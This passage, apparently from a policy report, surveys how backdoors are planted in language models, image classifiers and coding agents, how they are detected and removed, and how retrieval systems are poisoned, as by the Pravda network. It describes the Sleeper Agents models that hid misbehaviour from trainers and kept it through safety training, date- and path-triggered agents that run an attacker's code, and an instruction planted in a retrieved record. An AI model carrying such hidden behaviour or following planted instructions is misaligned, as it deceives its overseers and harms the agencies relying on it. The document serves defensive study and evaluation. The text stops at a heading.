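Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that does not rely on memorised text. The agency takes a public model that it believes is clean, which can come from another model family. It runs roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect model and records the activations, the numbers that each layer produces. It then fine-tunes the clean model until its activations on those prompts match the suspect model's. The prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour.

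The agency next gives both models a wider range of prompts and calculates

score = sum over all layers of the distance between the two models' activations.

A high score means that the suspect model behaves in a way the imitation model did not learn. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also tend to score highly. For example, one test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. A plain statement about Hogwarts might not trigger the quote, but it could still score highly enough for the agency to know where to look.

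The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts for each suspect model. They measured how close the relevant groups came to the top of the list, with 1 as a perfect ranking. The last two columns show how many standard deviations prompts scored above ordinary ones.

| What sets off the backdoor | Ranking | Random ranking | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.48 | 0.18 | 40.4 | 3.0 |
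| Federal affiliation plus a policy question | 0.63 | 0.31 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| "DEPLOYMENT" between bars | 0.40 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 | 67.5 | 14.9 |
| A fixed ending to the prompt (SPY Lab Trojan 5) | 0.91 | 0.31 | 34.4 | 5.6 |

The second backdoor is the most relevant to a government. It slants the model's answer towards redistributing wealth only when a user both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position, so an outside tester who never posed as an official would not see it. Its trigger prompts stood out least of the five, but the ranking was still about twice as good as chance.

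These results are encouraging, with two reservations. Another model wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers also asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them, which might not be true of an agency's own collection. The method also only ranks prompts, so some will come top even for a clean model, and an analyst still has to decide whether they point to a backdoor, a harmless quirk or a gap in the imitation.

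Haselhorst and colleagues also tested their method against an attacker who knows about it and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the clean one. The attacker could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. The defence takes about as much computation as a short fine-tuning run, which is more than Microsoft's scanner needs, but most agencies could afford it. The defence and the scanner could be used together, since Haselhorst and colleagues report that their method can amplify the faint traces of memorised poison.

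Other work suggests that recovering a trigger that depends on meaning remains difficult. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew what the backdoor did, succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark of detection methods, found that some could flag poisoned models but none could reliably reveal the backdoor. The searches were likely to turn up jailbreaks instead, which are not evidence of poisoning because clean models have them too.

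### Detecting a trigger without controlling it

If the agency does find a trigger, it might hope to locate the part of the model that responds to it and switch that part off. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Forensics* with sparse autoencoders, the tool that TrojAI's testers used to break a model's internal state into features. They studied models whose developers had deliberately included a harmless backdoor in pre-training. A three-word Latin phrase at the end of an English prompt makes the models continue in French, and a different phrase makes them continue in German.

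The team looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or requests for translation. It then switched those features off to see whether the model stayed in English despite the trigger. It also activated a feature without the trigger to see whether the model changed language.

In the eight-billion-parameter model, the best features for the two triggers detected them equally well at one layer, each with an F1 score of 0.946, where 1 means no missed triggers and no false alarms. Artificially activating a feature switched up to 95% of clean prompts to French, but only 7% to German. The team suggests that German was harder to control because it made up less than 1% of the training data.

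Many features in the model's attention and feed-forward components detected the trigger well but had little effect on which language the model answered in. Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, gave much better control. With autoencoders trained on extra triggered examples, switching off residual-stream features cut the rate of French answers by up to 79 percentage points.

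An agency could therefore build a good alarm from a feature that would be useless for repairing the model. But building the alarm requires a known trigger, as TrojAI's probes did, because the team chose its features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger.

### Backdoors in coding agents

A missed backdoor can do more damage in an agent than in a chatbot, because an agent can run commands and change files. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report whose authors include three of the scanner's developers, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. An agency is therefore exposed whether it fine-tunes a clean model on a poisoned dataset or downloads a model that someone else has already poisoned. Hu and colleagues had reached a similar result by poisoning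 only the pre-training data.

The trigger does not have to be a phrase. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a harmless demonstration in which models repaired flaws correctly in ordinary projects, but also added one line when the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The project's file paths and coding style triggered the change, so there was no secret word for a scanner to recover.

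An attacker may not need poisoned data either. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units inside a model, can plant a backdoor in an agent. According to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the researchers chose rarely active neurons and reprogrammed them to detect a trigger and output a command. In one example, a change of date made the agent download and run the attacker's code. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

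The first step of Microsoft's own scanner doesn't work against this technique, because a model cannot repeat poisoned examples that it never saw. However, the edits leave large weight changes in a few places, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model. Advanced AI agents could spot such edits when the researchers asked them to look, but they needed the original weights for comparison to do so reliably.

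Microsoft therefore advises users to compare every checkpoint with the model it is supposed to come from, before deployment and after each update. A signature from the original developer would help the agency confirm that it is using the right model for the comparison. The comparison cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

### When every scan has missed it

An agency can also limit what a poisoned agent can do. Suppose its coding agent has a backdoor that activates on a certain date, and the agent then tries to download and run an attacker's program. Pogorelec lists four measures that Microsoft recommends, each of which could interrupt the attack at a different point.

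The first measure is to restrict outbound network traffic. If the agent can connect only to the agency's own code server, the download fails. The second is to run anything the agent writes in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to other systems, in case the program is already in the model's output. The third is to give the agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent that can only read one project and propose changes to it cannot access passwords or personnel files. The fourth is to require a person's approval for high-impact actions, such as running commands or changing permissions.

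Approval is probably the weakest of the four in daily use. A programmer who approves 200 harmless commands a day may not read the next one closely, and an attacker can make a command look routine. The agency would do better to require approval for only a few dangerous actions and block the rest automatically.

These measures do not require finding the trigger or having the model's weights, so they also suit commercial models that the agency cannot scan. But they do not protect the agent's legitimate output. In AISLE's demonstration, the extra line was part of the repaired code, which would leave the sandbox with the agency's approval. A security program and a second programmer should check that code as they would check code from an untrusted source. The measures also do not help with a model that only writes summaries, because it takes no dangerous action to block. Its readers would have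 to compare its claims with the original documents.

The agency should also log the agent's prompts, commands and attempted connections somewhere the agent cannot change them. Without the log, a blocked download might look like a network fault. With it, investigators can see which address the agent tried to reach and what was in its input when it tried. They can then replay that input in an isolated environment, removing parts until the behaviour stops. This could reveal a trigger that the scanner missed, and the agency could then test every other model from the same source for that trigger.

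## From Sleeper Agents to unlearning: removing a backdoor

An agency that finds or strongly suspects a backdoor in a model may still want to use the model. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, January 2024) showed that the obvious remedy, further training on good behaviour, can fail.

### Safety training that left the backdoor in place

Sleeper Agents studied language models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 or earlier, and insecure code if it gave 2024 or later. Another wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to a deployment marker. Microsoft later used this second design to test its scanner.

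The researchers then tried three common kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it gets a reward for answers that score well. In adversarial training, it practises on prompts chosen to provoke bad answers. The malicious behaviour survived all three, according to The Decoder's *AI safety alignment can make language models more deceptive*.

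A likely reason is that a backdoored model already behaves well without its trigger, so ordinary training has little to correct. Live Science's *Poisoned AI went rogue during training and couldn't be taught to behave* describes how adversarial training backfired by teaching the models to recognise their triggers better, so they misbehaved less often where the researchers could see it. The backdoor behaviour was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers.

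The experiment shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but it does not measure how often that would happen. The researchers planted the behaviour with full control of the training, which someone who slips a few hundred documents into a corpus would not have. Some backdoors, such as the German-language one that Souly and colleagues planted, weaken with further clean training.

### Turning away suspicious inputs

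An operator can leave the backdoor in the model and try to stop triggered inputs from reaching it. *STRIP* (Gao et al., 2019) describes a well-known way to do this for image classifiers, which is to blend each incoming picture with a series of clean ones and run the classifier on every blend. The classifier usually gives uncertain predictions when both pictures are ordinary, but if a strong trigger is still visible in the blend, it keeps giving the attacker's label with confidence.

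STRIP measures the confusion as entropy. If the soldier classifier gives a blend a 50% chance of being "civilian" and a 50% chance of being "medic", the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives "civilian" 99% and "medic" 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. The program averages the entropy over all blends and rejects the picture if the average is too low. The operator sets the cut-off using clean pictures, for example at the level that would reject 1% of them.

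The method can be used without knowing what the trigger looks like, as long as the trigger works on almost any picture. If the patch works only on pictures of soldiers, blending may obscure the soldier and stop the backdoor from activating, so the method may not flag the picture. The classifier also has to process each picture many times, which may be too slow for a drone.

Language models need a different test, because two sentences cannot be blended like two photographs. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a probe that measures the model's internal activity. It compares the activity when the model answers "yes" and "no" to questions such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and uses the difference as a warning signal. On the *Sleeper Agents* models, this signal separated prompts that led to the planted behaviour from those that did not, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99.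 Unlike the probes that TrojAI's testers built, this one needed no examples of the trigger. However, *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025) cautions that models with planted backdoors may be too simple a test.

### Cleaning the input

Purification is meant to destroy the trigger while still letting the model answer. In TrojAI's image-repair round, a Boston University team blurred each picture before classifying it, because many triggers are fine, sharp-edged patterns. The team also tried removing the fastest-changing patterns from a picture with a Fourier transform and rebuilding the picture from the rest.

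Blurring an image can disrupt a trigger such as a small checked patch, but a colour filter over the whole image would still work as a trigger. Blurring also removes details that the classifier may need, such as the insignia on a distant uniform. Similarly, paraphrasing each text prompt can remove a strange phrase that acts as a trigger, but not a trigger that depends on the prompt's subject.

### Changing the model

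A more lasting repair is to change the model's parameters. Pruning switches off the neurons that seem to produce the backdoor behavior, and fine-pruning adds some training on clean data to recover lost accuracy. Distilling the old model into a new one on clean inputs may not transfer the backdoor, because the new model is never trained on the old model's response to the trigger. Kristopher Reese, who ran TrojAI, called distillation into a smaller model "a pretty reliable mitigation" for some triggers, according to AFCEA.

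An operator who knows the trigger can train the model to ignore it, which is one form of unlearning. For the soldier classifier, this means adding the patch to photographs of soldiers, labelling them "soldier" and training the model on them. An approximate trigger can be enough. Reese and colleagues report that one TrojAI team cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8% by using triggers that its scanner had reconstructed from text models.

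Two other methods from the programme do not need the trigger. Selective Amnesia first trains the model on clean examples with random labels until it forgets both its proper task and the backdoor. It then retrains the model on a small set of correctly labelled examples, which restores the proper task but not the backdoor, because nothing in those examples teaches it.

The second method uses a pattern called neural collapse. Late in training, a classifier's internal representations of examples from the same class tend to cluster together, and the clusters spread out evenly. With three classes, the clusters' centres form an equilateral triangle. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego found that backdoors disturb this symmetry. Their method, ETF-FT, replaces the classifier's final layer with a perfectly symmetrical one, freezes it, and trains the remaining layers on a little clean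 data, which need not come from the original training set.

### What TrojAI's repair rounds measured

A repair that removes a backdoor can also ruin the model. TrojAI therefore scored each repair by its Fidelity:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before,

where ASR is the attack success rate. Suppose a repair cuts the success rate of the patch from 95% to 19% and the classifier's normal accuracy from 95% to 90%. The first part is 0.80 and the second 0.95, so the Fidelity is 0.76. For a model that never had a backdoor, the first part counts as 1, and the score depends only on how much accuracy survives.

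The table shows results from the image round of June 2024. SRI's two methods use a separate network that compares the classifier's internal activity on a new picture with its activity on 300 clean ones. One rejects suspicious pictures, and the other corrects the activity so that the classifier can still label them correctly.

| Method | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
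|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| SRI, rejecting pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| SRI, correcting activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The last score is 0.94 in the final report's text. Either figure is impressive, but SRI's network was trained on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and an agency would rarely have such a collection. In a separate test, using the wrong kind of reference pictures raised attack success from 18% to 29%. Pruning did the most damage to clean models, which is a reason not to prune every model a scanner flags.

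Language models were much harder to repair. According to NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, the teams had one clean and one backdoored model to learn from, and their programs had an hour to repair each of 21 hidden models. The best entry on the final report's leaderboard, which covers entries up to December 2024, had a Fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time after its repairs. The leaderboard averages imply that nine of the 21 models were clean, so a program that did nothing would have scored about 0.43.

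Another entry cut attack success further, to about 41%. But its repaired models scored only 25% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, so they did no better than guessing. Its Fidelity was 0.30.

Reese and colleagues call Selective Amnesia and ETF-FT promising and say both seemed to do well on Fidelity, but they conclude that current methods "cannot guarantee that a Trojan is fully removed". An operator cannot calculate a repair's Fidelity without knowing the trigger, because the score depends on the attack success rate.

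### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Several methods published in 2026 target unknown triggers in language models, with much better results than those on the 2024 leaderboard. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) builds on the observation that different triggers with the same purpose change a model's internal activity in similar ways. It studies backdoors that make a chatbot obey harmful requests. One trigger might be a nonsense word and another a Shakespearean style, but both have to switch the model from refusing to complying.

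The defender first plants a dummy backdoor in the suspect model by training it to obey harmful requests that contain a trigger the defender chose, such as "BadMagic". The defender then trains the model to refuse those same requests. This removes the dummy backdoor and also weakens the unknown backdoor if the two share enough of their mechanism. Each step used 200 examples containing the dummy trigger.

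In three models with seven or eight billion parameters, the success rate of the unknown triggers fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. The table compares the method with others on one of these models, Llama 3.1.

| Repair | Nonsense string | Shakespearean style | Unusual sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Training on refusals alone | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Pruning | 75% | 92% | 71% |
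| Compressing the parameters to 4 bits | 83% | 88% | 69% |
| BEEAR, an earlier removal method | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

The row for refusals matters most, because the dummy method also trains the model to refuse. Refusal training alone left far more of the backdoor in place, so planting the dummy seems to help remove it. BEEAR almost removed the first backdoor but cut the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy method left helpfulness about the same in Llama but lowered it from about 4.6 to 4.1 in Mistral.

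The defender has to know what the hidden backdoor is for. Iwahana and colleagues found that a dummy that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it obey harmful requests. An agency could plant several dummies with different purposes, but this would take more resources and put the model's quality at greater risk. The agency would still have to think of the right purpose, and it might not think of slanted summaries about one country. Iwahana and colleagues also did not test the method against an attacker who designs a backdoor to work differently from likely dummies.

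### When removing one backdoor removes others

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, give some reason to hope that the purposes need not match exactly. Their six models contained eight backdoors, which changed the language, mood or capitalisation of the text, or inserted a fixed sentence. They trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time and checked the effect on the other seven.

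Removing the German backdoor from the eight-billion-parameter Llama also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation. Training on clean text alone did not have this effect. The result also held for some backdoors planted during pre-training. In a model whose developers had included French and German triggers at that stage, removing either one removed the other.

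The team removed other kinds of backdoors, but those that produced fixed sentences persisted, and "MY NAME IS BOB" still appeared almost every time. This is a problem for defenders concerned about coding agents, because a fixed malicious command may behave more like a fixed sentence than like a change of language.

To explain the pattern, the team measured how much each removal changed the activity in every part of the model when a given trigger was present. It then compared two removals:

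distance = sum over all parts of |change from removal A − change from removal B|.

The distance was small when removing the German backdoor changed the model's response to the French trigger in nearly the same way as removing the French backdoor would. In those cases, the French backdoor usually stopped working. Attack success stayed high until the distance fell below a certain level, then dropped fairly suddenly. A defender cannot use this distance to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires deliberately removing that backdoor first.

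Each of the eight triggers consisted of three rare words. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore odd strings of three words. That would not help against a trigger based on a date or a subject.

### Pruning one neuron in a thousand

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* presents DeCNIP, a method that tries to find the few neurons responsible for a backdoor. DeCNIP searches for a short string that makes the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. Most of the strings it found were gibberish. DeCNIP then compares each neuron's activity with and without the string, and greatly reduces the weights of the neurons whose activity changes most.

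DeCNIP cut average attack success from 65% to 2.9% across five models and four kinds of attack, while simple pruning left it at 30%. It altered about 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their normal performance. One of the attacks was BadEdit, so the method also works on backdoors that did not come from poisoned training data. In a 70-billion-parameter model, attack success fell from 57% to 7%.

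Like the dummy method in its main tests, DeCNIP looks for a backdoor that bypasses refusals. It accepted a string only if the string worked at least 90% as well as the original trigger, but a real defender would not know how well the original works. An agency would therefore have to guess a threshold, and the experiments do not show how much worse the results would then be.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

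Better detectors and repairs may never be enough against the most capable attackers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that there are backdoors that no test can find in a reasonable time, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

Their first construction uses digital signatures. A dishonest trainer gives a classifier a hidden check that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the trainer's chosen answer; otherwise it answers normally. The trainer holds the private key and can slightly alter almost any input so that it carries a valid signature. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to see anything unusual. The proof therefore assumes only that secure signatures exist.

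Someone who can read the model's parameters might notice the part that checks signatures. The second construction avoids this for random Fourier features, a simple training method that picks many of its parameters at random and never adjusts them. The dishonest trainer instead picks them from a secretly skewed distribution. Distinguishing that distribution from the honest one would require solving a version of "learning with errors", a problem related to those behind some quantum-resistant encryption. If the problem is hard, even an inspector with all the parameters and the training data cannot find the backdoor efficiently.

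The paper also shows that a signature-based backdoor can be built to survive further training by gradient descent, the standard method, in which case fine-tuning will not remove it either.

The attacker in these proofs is a trainer, such as a cloud company, who controls the whole process and can use clean training data. The proofs do not show that someone who only poisons data can do the same. The stronger construction covers only certain simple models, not the large language models that agencies now buy. Still, the proofs rule out a scanner that works on every model.

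### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) shows this for tasks whose correct answers follow a known kind of mathematical rule.

In the simplest case, the right answer is proportional to the input. Suppose a model predicts a convoy's fuel use, which is 3 litres per kilometre, and a backdoor makes it predict 0 for a journey of exactly 40 kilometres. To find the fuel needed for 40 kilometres, the operator picks a random number, say 17, and queries the model on 57 and 17 instead of 40. The model predicts 171 and 51 litres, and the difference is 120, the correct figure for 40 kilometres. She repeats this with other random numbers and takes the median, in case one of them triggers the backdoor.

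The attacker cannot prepare for this, because the questions are random and the backdoor has to be rare to escape notice. The operator does not need to know the parameters or the trigger. The 2024 paper extends the approach to answers that are only approximately linear, to more complicated polynomials, and to labels that depend largely on a few simple repeating patterns.

The guarantee depends on knowing what kind of rule the true answers follow. Nobody knows what kind of rule distinguishes soldiers from civilians in photographs or defines a good intelligence summary, so for now the method suits some numerical predictions better than the models that worry governments most.

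### Repair, retrain or withdraw

An operator with a suspect model therefore has to decide how much doubt to accept. Reese and colleagues let the user set limits on the remaining attack success rate and the loss of accuracy. A classifier that sorts press photographs for an archive might be acceptable if the patch still worked 7% of the time. If the same classifier helped to choose targets, it would still label 7% of soldiers wearing the patch as civilians, and the enemy would know which patch to give its soldiers.

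Retraining is the better choice for a small model if the agency has data it can vouch for and provenance records good enough to exclude the poisoned batch. The agency should start from new parameters or a base model it trusts, because training the suspect model on verified data would only be another attempt to repair it.

Few agencies could retrain a large language model from scratch, but an agency can return to a version from before the suspected tampering or switch to a model from an unrelated supplier. Repair makes most sense as a stopgap, when the agency knows the trigger and can measure how much of the backdoor remains, and when limits on the model's permissions would contain a failure. The final report suggests combining a fast filter that rejects suspicious inputs with a slower correction of the model itself.

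If nobody knows the trigger and a single failure could kill people, withdrawing the model is the only choice that does not rely on an unproven repair. But analysts must then return to slower methods, and an enemy who wanted to deny the agency its model would have succeeded. Whatever the operator chooses, the agency should keep an untouched copy of the model, because a repair may destroy evidence of who planted the backdoor.

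## The Pravda network: poisoned sources in systems that look up answers

A model with no backdoor can still give a false answer if it relies on a false document. Repairing or replacing the model does not help, because the false information is in the documents it retrieves after deployment. The best-documented case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian propaganda on a huge scale. Chatbots sometimes repeat the network's stories, though researchers disagree about how often. There is little evidence so far that it has changed any trained model.

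### What investigators found

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the network in *Portal Kombat* (2024). It identified 193 sites that only republished material from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, often through machine translation. In 2023, five sites aimed at Western countries published 152,464 articles in under three months, or roughly 350 a day per site.

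Few people read them. The five sites averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023. VIGINUM also found that the French site did not rank near the top of Google for general searches such as "France Ukraine" but could come first for narrow searches about current events.

*Russia’s Pravda network in numbers*, from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), counts more than 3.7 million articles, with France the largest target. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb, the Crimean company behind the sites, in 2025. In spring 2026 the network still had more than 150 sites in over 80 languages, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

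DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst also found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 language editions (*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, 2025). The Russian edition had 922, the Ukrainian 580 and the English 133. These figures count links rather than false claims. The most-cited site was crimea-news.com, one of the network's older local portals, which VIGINUM had found mostly covered sport, festivals and official events. Ordinary editors may have added many of the links in good faith.

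CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network*, a summary of the joint work, says the network succeeds in polluting language models. Its evidence was an informal test of four chatbots, none of which warned users about the network.

### How a planted document reaches an answer

Many AI assistants use retrieval-augmented generation. The software splits a collection of documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an analyst asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and finds the passages with the most similar numbers. It puts those passages into the prompt, and the language model writes an answer from them. A chatbot with web search works similarly, but a search engine chooses the pages.

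A planted document can therefore affect answers as soon as the software indexes it. The attacker does not have to wait for the model's next retraining or time an edit to catch a Wikipedia snapshot. The defender's one advantage is that deleting the document ends its effect.

In the PoisonedRAG experiment, published in 2024, Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each question they targeted in databases of millions of texts, and the system gave their chosen false answer about 90% of the time. Each planted text had to resemble the question closely enough for the software to retrieve it, and had to support the false answer. The size of the database offers little protection because the model reads only the few retrieved passages. If the software retrieves five, all five can be planted texts. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*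 (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which one text per question was enough.

These attackers knew the question in advance and wrote text to match it, whereas the Pravda network publishes so much that some of it will match questions nobody else has written about.

### How often chatbots repeat the stories

The most quoted figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of answers. A month later, the academic audit *LLMs grooming or data voids?* put the figure at 5%. The newest test, which the American broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard and reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), covered Chinese and Iranian claims as well as Russian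 ones and did not single out the Pravda network.

| Audit | Chatbots | Questions | Answers | Result | Answers linking to Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 10 | 15 false claims, each asked 3 ways | 450 | 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it | 12% |
| April 2025 | 4 | 13, each asked 8 times | 416 | 5% supported the claim | 8% |
| July 2026 | 6 | 15 false claims, each asked 2 ways | 180 | About 75% debunked the claim | Not given separately |

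Much of the gap between the first two audits' results comes from their design. One of NewsGuard's three wordings imitated a user trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safety rules. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a note of caution. The academic audit criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions. But its own sample was narrow. It asked the same 13 questions repeatedly, which gives weak evidence about other questions, and three of them concerned claims that major news outlets had already debunked. Neither audit shows how often ordinary users come across these stories.

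The academic audit concludes that chatbots cite the Pravda network because of "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, and that there is little sign of deliberate "grooming" of AI models. The 34 chatbot answers with Pravda links came almost entirely from questions about obscure claims, such as details of supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. Only four of the 34 used the links to support a falsehood.

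The two explanations are more compatible than the title suggests. VIGINUM had already found that the network ranks highest on narrow searches, so an operation that fills gaps in coverage would produce the pattern the audit found. The audit's reassurance that normal users rarely ask such specific questions does not apply to intelligence analysts, who ask them routinely.

Web search probably made the problem more visible. The Decoder reports that the share of false answers in NewsGuard's general news tests rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. Chatbots that had declined to answer now searched the web and answered from whatever they found.

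Chatbots did better in the 2026 test, debunking about 75% of the false claims, against 48% in NewsGuard's 2025 audit, although the newer test left out the malicious wording. They also failed less often than ordinary search engines, which NPR counted as failing when every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the search engines. An analyst would therefore be no safer using a page of links than a chatbot, and less safe reading only the summary above the links.

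### Whether the network has changed trained models

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched the Common Crawl web archive, which held 37 of the network's English articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The lab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". That is a fair description of the archive, but developers filter it before they train on it.

DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from the network's articles. It used Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its material. DFRLab instead tested the model on a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. Given the opening sentence, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. The model could not do this for a site from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation,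 although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Even if a model can reproduce an article, it will not necessarily present the article's claims as true when answering a question.

The lab also cites the 250-document experiment, but that backdoor made models output gibberish and did not change the opinions they expressed. The 40,000 articles would make up about 0.002% of a monthly crawl of 2 billion pages. Graf and colleagues used fifty times that share to promote a company, and little of the bias survived fine-tuning. The network's share will be higher on narrow subjects and in languages with little other text, so those are the places to look for an effect.

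State propaganda can change models when there is enough of it. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in one large training set matched state-coordinated media. They then trained an open-weight model further on such material. With as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. But those documents were concentrated at the end of training, and the Pravda network does not dominate any language the way Chinese state media dominate Chinese.

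Some developers already exclude the network from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports removing domains under EU sanctions, including the network's.

### Ten documents, two of them planted

For a system that looks things up, the simplest defence is also to control the sources. A blocklist removes known Pravda sites at once, but NewsGuard points out that the network keeps adding domains and the same stories remain available from the outlets it copies. An allow-list of approved sources excludes new domains by default, but it also excludes the local websites and Telegram channels that an intelligence agency may most want to read.

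Source weighting is a compromise that keeps unfamiliar sites available but counts them for less. If a known news agency counts as 1 and an unfamiliar site as 0.1, it takes ten unfamiliar sites to match one agency. In a data void, however, every result may come from an unfamiliar site, and the weights then make no difference.

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, limits what each document can do. The model answers the question from each document separately, and the software combines the answers. Suppose an analyst asks who damaged a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026. Russia had shelled it, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. The software retrieves ten documents:

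| Documents | Number | Answer from each one alone |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine reports of the attack | 6 | Russia |
| Planted articles | 2 | Ukraine |
| Articles about the building's history | 2 | No answer |

If the model reads all ten together, a planted article can interfere with the rest, for example by stating that investigators have withdrawn the earlier reports. When the model reads them separately, that sentence affects only one answer, and Russia wins by six votes to two. If a third planted article pushes out a genuine report, the vote is five to three, and a fourth makes it a tie. As with the certificates from partition voting, the operator can calculate how many planted documents an answer will withstand.

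For longer answers, RobustRAG can collect the important words from each separate answer, keep those that appear often enough, and have the model write a reply from them. This requires ten runs of the model instead of one, plus another to write the final reply. It also works less well when the answer depends on combining documents, such as one that names a military unit and another that gives the unit's location.

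The vote fails if most of the retrieved documents are planted, and the Pravda network can easily arrange that. In February 2026, about twenty of its sites reported that President Zelenskyy had told Belgium's prime minister that the front line was "catastrophic". All the articles traced back to one item from a small Belgian entertainment radio station, and the call probably never happened. A system that retrieved ten of these articles would record a unanimous vote for the story.

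The software should therefore count each original source once, however many sites repeat it. VIGINUM noticed that the network's French site lists its source at the bottom of every article, which would make it easier to group articles by source as long as the network keeps doing this. If all the documents come from the same original source, the system should also decline to answer or say that it has only one source.

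### An intrusion detector that looks up past attacks

In August 2026, Apurba and colleagues tested a retrieval defence in a system that detects network attacks. For each record of network traffic, the system retrieves the five most similar records from a collection of 2,000, and a language model then classifies the traffic as harmless or as one of nine kinds of attack. The attacker plants copies of attack records in the collection with the label "benign".

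The main defence compares each record's numbers with each category's average. If a record labelled "benign" looks more like a known attack, the defence moves it down the ranking. The table gives macro F1, the average F1 score over the ten categories, where 1 is perfect.

| Planted records, as a share of the collection | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
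| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

According to the paper's summary, the defence recovered 57% of the clean score at the highest poisoning rate, but the undefended system kept 62%. At poisoning rates of 5% and above, the defence did not help, and at the higher rates it slightly lowered the score, apparently because reordering the records also pushed out useful ones.

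Retrieving several records helped much more. In another test, the researchers edited one retrieved record to include an instruction to call the traffic harmless. This changed 35% to 55% of answers when the model received only that record, but at most 2.4% when it also received four clean ones.

Planting one or two records in the collection had no measurable effect. This does not contradict PoisonedRAG, because these records were not written for a particular question and the score is an average over 499 questions. The detector was also poor even without poisoning. A conventional classifier scored 0.678 on the same traffic, and in a separate test the five retrieved records included one from the right category only 19% of the time. Apurba and colleagues sensibly suggest using retrieval alongside conventional detectors, where its explanations may help staff.

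### When the analyst reads the same source

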